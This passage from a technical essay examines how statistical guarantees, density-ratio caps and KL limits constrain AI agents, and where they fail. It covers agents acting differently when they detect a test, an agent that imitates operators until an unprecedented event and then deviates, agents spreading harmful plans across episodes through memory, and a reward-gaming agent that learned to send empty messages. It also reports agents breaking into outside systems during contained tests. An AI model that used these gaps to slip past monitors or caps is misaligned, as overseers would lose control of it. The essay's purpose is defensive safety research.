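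WATCH runs a second martingale on the features alone to help explain alarms. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the environment's response has probably changed. If both do, the features have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work. In the experiments, a classifier estimated the density ratios, so a bad estimate could also have caused an alarm. Using exact action probabilities would rule out this cause for the part of the shift that comes from the policy.

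The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because the test pools all cases and may miss harm that rises in one group and falls in another. The false-alarm guarantee also requires that, given which earlier cases occurred, a new case not depend on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction, after finding a three-observation counterexample to their original theorem. A fixed policy in a stable environment satisfies the condition, but an agent that learns from its cases in sequence may not.

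### People who respond to the policy

Deploying a policy can change the environment, which researchers call performativity. For example, if an agent approves more requests, people may send it more dubious ones. The first and third factors of the weight then depend on the new policy, and we can't learn from the old policy's log how people will respond to the new one.

Suppose the probability that a risky action causes harm is 10% plus one fifth of the frequency with which the agent takes it. The reference policy takes the action 10% of the time, so the harm rate in the log is 12%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer lets the agent take the action 41.7% of the time. People adapt, so the harm rate rises to 18.3% and the overall risk is 7.6%. Recalibrating on the new data lowers the frequency to 27.3% and the risk to 4.2%. With further rounds, the frequency settles at about 31% and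 the risk at 5%.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies coverage at such a stable point and how much additional data performativity requires. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly, with credit default as a test case. A guarantee that holds only at the stable point doesn't cover the deployments that lead there, and the first deployment in the example exceeded the limit by half. If people keep adapting, as an attacker would, there may be no stable point. A developer can measure how people respond by giving different policies to separate groups of users, but this randomizes the policy, not just the action.

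### Decisions that affect each other

Jin and colleagues assume that each outcome depends only on the action taken in that case. This assumption often fails when many copies of an agent share a server, a budget or a code base. Suppose two copies each choose between A and B, and harm occurs half the time when both choose B and never otherwise. Under the reference policy, each copy independently chooses B 10% of the time, so a logged choice of B leads to harm only 5% of the time.

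The deployed policy takes B 90% of the time. Weighting single decisions by their exact density ratios predicts a risk of 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%, but the true risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 50% = 40.5%. The weighting adjusts how often one copy takes B, but leaves the other copy's behavior as it was in the log.

Treating each pair of decisions as a single case gives the right answer. Both copies choose B in 1% of logged pairs and would do so in 81% of deployed pairs, so the density ratio is 81. By the earlier sample-size rule, 90% coverage requires about 729 pairs. With ten copies, the ratio is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, which makes the correction impractical.

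The sampler's randomness helps to detect interference. Because the copies draw independently, the developer can take the cases where one copy drew B and compare its outcomes when the other copy drew A with its outcomes when the other drew B. A randomization test can then show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. But the developer can test only for connections they already suspect, and agents can affect each other in too many ways to list.

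### An agent that expects a test

An agent may behave differently when it expects a test. Suppose it takes action B 10% of the time when the developer runs it on old contexts, but 50% of the time in real use. Weights based on the 10% figure assume a probability of B that is 40 percentage points too low, so a nominal 90% guarantee ensures only 50% coverage.

A language model with fixed parameters can't change its probabilities unless its input changes. The developer can therefore save complete inputs and the resulting probabilities from real use, then rerun the model on exact copies of those inputs. If the engine gives reproducible results, the new probabilities should match the saved ones. If they don't, the model, the software or some unrecorded part of the input must have changed.

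Exact copies don't help if the calibration data came from artificial tests. The agent might infer from a fictional company name or an unusually tidy folder that nothing is at stake, and the log would then lack contexts without such cues. Calibrating on ordinary use of the reference policy avoids this problem. The agent could still respond to a cue that first appears after calibration, such as a later date, and replaying old inputs would not reveal that.

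## Do novel strategies defeat every such assumption?

Novel strategies don't necessarily defeat guarantees based on an agent's own randomness, because a method can prevent the agent from acting on them. A skeptic can object that even with exact probabilities, complete logs and a stable environment, a capable agent will find strategies the reference policy never used. No past case would resemble those actions, and no weighting could supply the missing outcomes. The strongest version of this objection, that capability alone defeats every such guarantee, is only partly provable.

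### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the deployed policy puts 30% of its probability on a behavior N that the reference policy shows once in 100,000 cases. The probability that a log of 10,000 cases from the reference policy contains no instance of N is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90. Now suppose N never causes harm in one possible world and always does in another, while everything else the agent might do is safe in both. The deployed policy's risk is 0% in the first world and 30% in the second, but a log without N looks the same in both.

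No analysis of the log can reliably distinguish the two worlds. The log can differ between them only if it contains N, which happens about 9.5% of the time. Any method that uses the log to approve the deployed policy when the risk appears to be below 10% therefore has approval rates that differ by at most 9.5 percentage points between the two worlds. If the developer tolerates a wrong approval in 5% of logs from the harmful world, the method can approve the policy in at most 14.5% of logs from the harmless world. Knowing the exact action probabilities doesn't help, because they are the same in both worlds.

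The developer needs either examples of N or knowledge from outside the log, such as a physical limit on the damage N could do. The developer would need about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing N even once. Forced exploration would produce examples sooner, but only if N is on the list of permitted actions, which requires someone to have thought of it already.

The guarantee of weighted conformal prediction still holds in this example, but it is useless for N. The density ratio of N is 30,000, so when the agent takes N, the new case has about 81% of the total weight and the margin is infinite.

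### Staying close to an imitation

The trusted policy is often that of a group of people, whose action probabilities nobody knows. Developers can train a model to imitate them and then limit the agent's KL divergence from the imitation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a limit restrains a capable agent much less than it seems to.

Their simplest point is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can be far apart even if each is close to a third. Suppose human operators never delete backups, and an imitator trained on their records deletes them 1% of the time. The divergence from the operators to the imitator is about 0.01 nats. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the operators is infinite because the agent sometimes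 does what they never do. Training an imitator makes the first of these divergences small, but that doesn't limit how far the agent can be from the operators.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the operators' behavior. It gives each explanation a prior weight of 2^(−length), where the length is that of the explanation's program in bits, and updates the weights as it sees more behavior. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time the agent gets access to a certain system. Once E happens, the theorem says, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator. The proof limits its divergence to Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, where

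Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d.

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that describes it, U is the reward function, and v is the reward the policy is meant to exceed. ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant.

The proof pairs each program in the imitator's collection with a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with a reward above v and follows it. This change adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the variant's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions before E, so no amount of data from before E can change their relative weights. When E happens, the variants still hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator must therefore give every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the reward-seeking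 policy, even if the operators would never behave that way.

Simple events matter because their K(E) is small. More training data leaves fewer of them unprecedented, but the supply is practically inexhaustible. For example, reaching step one trillion is unprecedented until it happens and takes only a few symbols to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A patient agent can imitate the operators until such an event occurs, using none of its KL budget, and then stop imitating them.

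The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including an ideal imitator that isn't computable and that real language models only resemble. It proves that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator, but not that training would find it. The danger of such a policy is a separate premise, which holds if the reward is a poor measure of what people want. The researchers also give no numerical value for Δ. If Δ were 20 bits, a KL budget of 14 nats would be enough to allow the policy, but if it were 1,000 bits, the theorem would leave open the possibility that a tight budget rules the policy out.

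### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded according to how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's base policy. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty on KL divergence, but it was either too weak to restrain the agent or too strong for it to learn. They then built a KL budget into the agent's network, allowing 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

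The agents learned to send empty messages because the student tended to reply with empty messages, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added little to it. Agents with 20 nats also removed the blank lines between messages to fit more rewards into the conversation. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

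A budget of 10 nats can turn a behavior with a probability of one in 22,026 into a certainty. The researchers consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student's remarks. If they're right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. But they didn't measure this, and the experiment used a single opening dialogue. They also dropped one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had learned too little.

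When the conversation was twice as long but the budget was the same, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The average divergence per token had halved, so a per-token limit would have seemed stricter even though the behavior stayed the same or got worse.

In practice, a conformal guarantee depends on whose actions are in the log. Prinster and colleagues allow the reference policy to be a model trained on known safe actions. If the developer runs that model, records its probabilities and counts the harm it causes, the density ratios are correct and the model's safety has been measured. If the developer instead combines the operators' records with the model's probabilities, the ratios have the wrong denominator, and the operators' good record doesn't show that the model is safe.

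A very loose density-ratio cap would permit the policy in the theorem, which satisfies a cap of 2^Δ relative to the imitator. With Δ = 20, the policy can be about as rare as the one-in-a-million disaster discussed earlier, so a tight cap restrains it far better than a KL limit does. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

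### What an enforced cap does to novel behavior

An outside sampler can enforce a cap regardless of the agent's policy. If the cap lets no action be more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, behavior N has a probability of at most 0.1%, so the risk in the harmful world is at most 0.1% instead of 30%. A strategy that the reference policy never uses still has a probability of zero.

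Conformal policy control, which sets the limit from the log, gives a similar result. Suppose the target risk is 10% and the 10,000 logged cases contain no harm and no N. If the new policy takes N with probability p, the density ratio is 100,000p for N and about 1 − p for everything else. The method assumes that the next case has the largest ratio and does the greatest possible harm, so it requires

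100,000p / (10,000(1 − p) + 100,000p) ≤ 10%.

The largest p that passes is about 1.1%. The developer can't tell which world this is, so they allow N about 1.1% of the time in both. In the harmful world, the risk is about 1.1%, well below the target. In the harmless world, the agent mostly behaves like the reference policy and loses almost all the benefit of its new strategy.

An agent might try to get around the sampler by proposing N almost every time. This can work if the developer picks the clipping threshold β by hand, because β is not itself the cap. If the optimized policy proposes N 99.9% of the time and β is 5, N still makes up 4.8% of the accepted proposals. Calibration would again stop at 1.1%.

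The strong claim is therefore wrong about guarantees with an enforced limit, because they depend on what the sampler lets through, however inventive the agent's proposals are. The skeptic can reply that an agent limited this way is hardly worth having, since the developer wanted its new strategies. That is correct for strategies far outside the log, and the two-worlds argument shows that no better method could release them safely on the same evidence.

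### Where the cap stops protecting

The calculation for N used the true largest density ratio. The experiments by Prinster and colleagues instead used the largest ratio in a sample, which can miss rare actions. If a developer drew 1,000 actions from the reference policy, there would be a 99% chance that none was N. In that case, the largest sampled ratio would be about 1, the check would pass at every setting, and the developer would release the full optimized policy with its 30% risk. Sampling from each candidate policy is safer, because N becomes more common as the candidates approach the optimized policy. Even so, a behavior with a 1% probability has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 100 draws.

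An unprecedented context is a more serious problem. The cap limits the agent relative to the reference policy in the same context, but nobody may know what the reference policy would do there or how much harm would follow. Suppose the reference policy causes harm 0.1% of the time in ordinary contexts and 20% of the time in a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the log. With a cap of 5, the agent's risk is at most 0.6% if the mix of contexts stays the same as in the log. If the rare contexts become 10% of all cases, the risk can reach 10.45% even though the agent stays within the cap.

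Agents can bring about such contexts themselves, for example by gaining access to a system that the calibration didn't cover. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that were meant to be contained. In such a context, the reference policy may be only an imitator's guess, and according to the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, that guess will include simple behaviors that no operator would choose.

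A long plan can also be new as a whole even when every step is ordinary. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, each of which the reference policy would take with probability 10% if the earlier ones had happened. The reference policy would then complete the plan with probability one in ten billion. If the agent may take each step with up to five times the reference policy's probability, it can take every step with probability 50%, which raises the probability of the plan to one in 1,024. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent would have a 62% chance of completing the plan at least once. The ratios multiply over the steps, so a cap on each step only weakly limits the probability of the whole plan.

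A sampler can instead enforce the cap over the whole episode. It multiplies the ratios of the steps so far and restricts the next step so that the product can't exceed the cap. This is always possible, because following the reference policy leaves the product unchanged. With a cap of 5 per episode, the plan's probability is at most 5 in 10 billion. The network in the silent-teacher experiment tracked its KL budget similarly, subtracting each token's log ratio from the remainder.

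However, an agent that can store notes or files could spread a plan over several episodes. A single budget would then have to cover all the episodes that those records connect. An agent with permanent memory would have one budget for its entire deployment. Once it had used that up, it could only behave like the reference policy or take actions that are more probable under the reference policy than under its own.

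### Describing actions more coarsely

A strategy may look new only because actions are logged in too much detail. An agent that writes a program nobody has written before might still be doing something familiar, such as editing a file in a project folder. The density ratio for the exact program might be infinite, but if such edits make up 20% of the reference policy's actions and 40% of the deployed policy's, the ratio for the category is 2. By the earlier sample-size rule, 90% coverage then needs only about 18 cases.

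Grouping actions into coarser categories cannot raise the largest ratio. A category's ratio is the deployed policy's total probability for it divided by the reference policy's. If every action in the category has a ratio of at most B, so does the category.

The correction fails if the two policies choose differently within a category and the difference affects the outcome, as with the categories considered for forced exploration. Suppose the reference policy's edits cause harm 1% of the time. Half of the deployed policy's edits use a new technique that causes harm 50% of the time, and the other half cause harm at the old 1% rate. Weighting by category gives a predicted harm rate of 1% for the deployed policy, but the true rate is 25.5%. No one can detect the error from the log because it contains no uses of the new technique, so the two-worlds argument applies again within the category.

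Landesberg and Narayan test an assumption of this kind instead of relying on it. A judge model scores each response, and they use a small labeled sample to learn how the scores relate to real quality. For every new policy, they then label some fresh responses and check whether the average prediction error is still zero. A copy of the original policy, a larger model and a policy with a modified prompt all passed this test. A deliberately unhelpful policy failed because its real quality was on average 0.31 lower than predicted from the judge's scores.

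That audit is possible because people can generate and grade a response without acting on it. To audit an agent's actions, experts would have to review proposed actions before anyone carried them out, or testers would have to accept some harm. A rare failure may also barely change the average. If a new technique appears in 1% of actions, a random audit of 250 actions has about an 8% chance of including no examples of it. The audit measures average quality, whereas a conformal margin requires the whole distribution of outcomes to be the same within each category.

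Developers can sometimes make the assumption true by restricting the agent's interface. If the agent can only select "restart the server" from a menu and a fixed program carries out the restart, there are no hidden details for a new technique to change. The agent can still combine menu items in new ways, but the episode cap covers those combinations. The drawback is that the agent can no longer do anything that requires writing its own commands.

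### Reference policies that ask for help

An imitator can't rule out some actions that its operators would never take, so it gives them some probability. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the operators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

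A small example with three equally plausible models shows the difference from an ordinary average:

| | Edit | Read | Delete | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 80% | 19% | 1% | – |
| Model 3 | 85% | 10% | 5% | – |
| Ordinary average | 85% | 13% | 2% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

A density-ratio cap of 10 would let an agent delete files up to 20% of the time if the ratio is measured against the average imitator, but never if it is measured against the cautious one.

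The guarantee requires the true model of the operators to stay in the set. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it, where α is a setting of the imitator, not a failure rate. If α is smaller than δ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the operators would. So any limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the operators, and the same is true of a ratio cap.

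This deals with the missing triangle inequality. It also helps in unprecedented contexts, where plausible models tend to disagree, so the minimums are low and the agent asks for help. The operator's answer shows what a trusted person would do in that context, which is the information the log lacked.

How often the agent would ask for help is uncertain. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two colleagues shows that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time, so requests must become rare. But a help probability that falls as t^(−0.4) satisfies this and would still mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The condition on α can also be demanding. If the shortest program for the operators' behavior has 1,000 bits, α must be below 2^(−1000), and the imitator has to consider a huge number of models before it acts alone.

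Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic tasks. The researchers suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because the models might all leave out the same possibility. The method also assumes that a person is available and that waiting is safe. It protects only against actions the operators would avoid. If they sometimes make harmful mistakes, an agent within the cap can make the same mistakes more often.

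### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

How often agents find strategies outside their reference policy's range is partly an empirical question. Researchers have studied it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. They compare the trained model with the original, or base, model using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should match the trained one when k is large.

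Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models did catch up with the trained ones and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The pattern was similar in coding and visual reasoning. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results, since a manual check of 25 hard problems that a base model had solved found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

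They also report that the base model assigns the trained model's solutions about the same likelihood as its own typical ones. This evidence is more limited because it comes from two problems, with 16 responses from each model. The measure is also a per-token average, which can hide extreme density ratios for long responses.

The developers of ProRL, a longer training procedure with measures to keep the model exploring, claimed the opposite, that enough reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested two ProRL models problem by problem, mostly with thousands of attempts each. The second version solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. In a few types of puzzle, the first version kept its advantage over the base model even at the largest number of attempts. Both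 sides are therefore partly right, because training with ProRL added some abilities but lost more.

A problem the base model "never solved" may still be possible for it. After 8,192 failures in a row, the model's success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at the 95% confidence level. Behavior N, at one in 100,000, would usually count as outside the base model's range in these tests, although its probability is positive.

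The guarantee depends more on the size of the density ratio than on whether a solution is strictly new. On a hard graph-coloring task, the ProRL model succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time and the base model 12%, and both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. By the standard of this debate, training added nothing on that task, and a ratio of about 8 is easy to handle. Training would also count as adding nothing on a problem that the base model solves once in 5,000 attempts and the trained model solves half the time. But the ratio there is 2,500, and 90% coverage needs about 22,500 logged attempts.

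Wu and colleagues also show that, in theory, the ideal result of training under a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor. This factor is at most 1/c, where c is the base model's probability of success. If c is one in 4,096, complete success requires a KL divergence of only 8.3 nats from the base model, which is less than the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment. A trained model can therefore stay within the base model's range and still have very large density ratios.

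Loss of range matters when a developer uses the trained model as the next reference policy. In one run that Wu and colleagues followed, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 training steps. A log from the later model would contain fewer kinds of behavior and overlap less with the next policy.

This kind of training seldom discovers rare strategies. It typically samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers fail, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the reward. Behavior with a probability of one in 100,000 appears in only 0.008% of groups of eight, so it is likely to be absent from any given group, as it is from the developer's log of 10,000 cases. But a training run may involve far more attempts than the log. Ten million attempts would include about a hundred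 instances of N, enough for training to start reinforcing a behavior that the developer has never seen.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, overcame the blind spot with help from a stronger model. They found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed it the stronger model's solutions to twenty of them, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base models' level. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's reasoning expanded the range of problems a model could solve, whereas reinforcement learning did not.

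These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, which mostly answered self-contained questions. Yue and colleagues suggest that what is missing may be interaction with an environment over many turns, which agents have. A deployed agent also constantly gets outside help from documents, tools and other agents. If the reference policy would respond to the same document the same way, the density ratio stays close to 1 however unusual the resulting strategy is. The novelty then comes from the context, and a cap on the policy does not protect against it.
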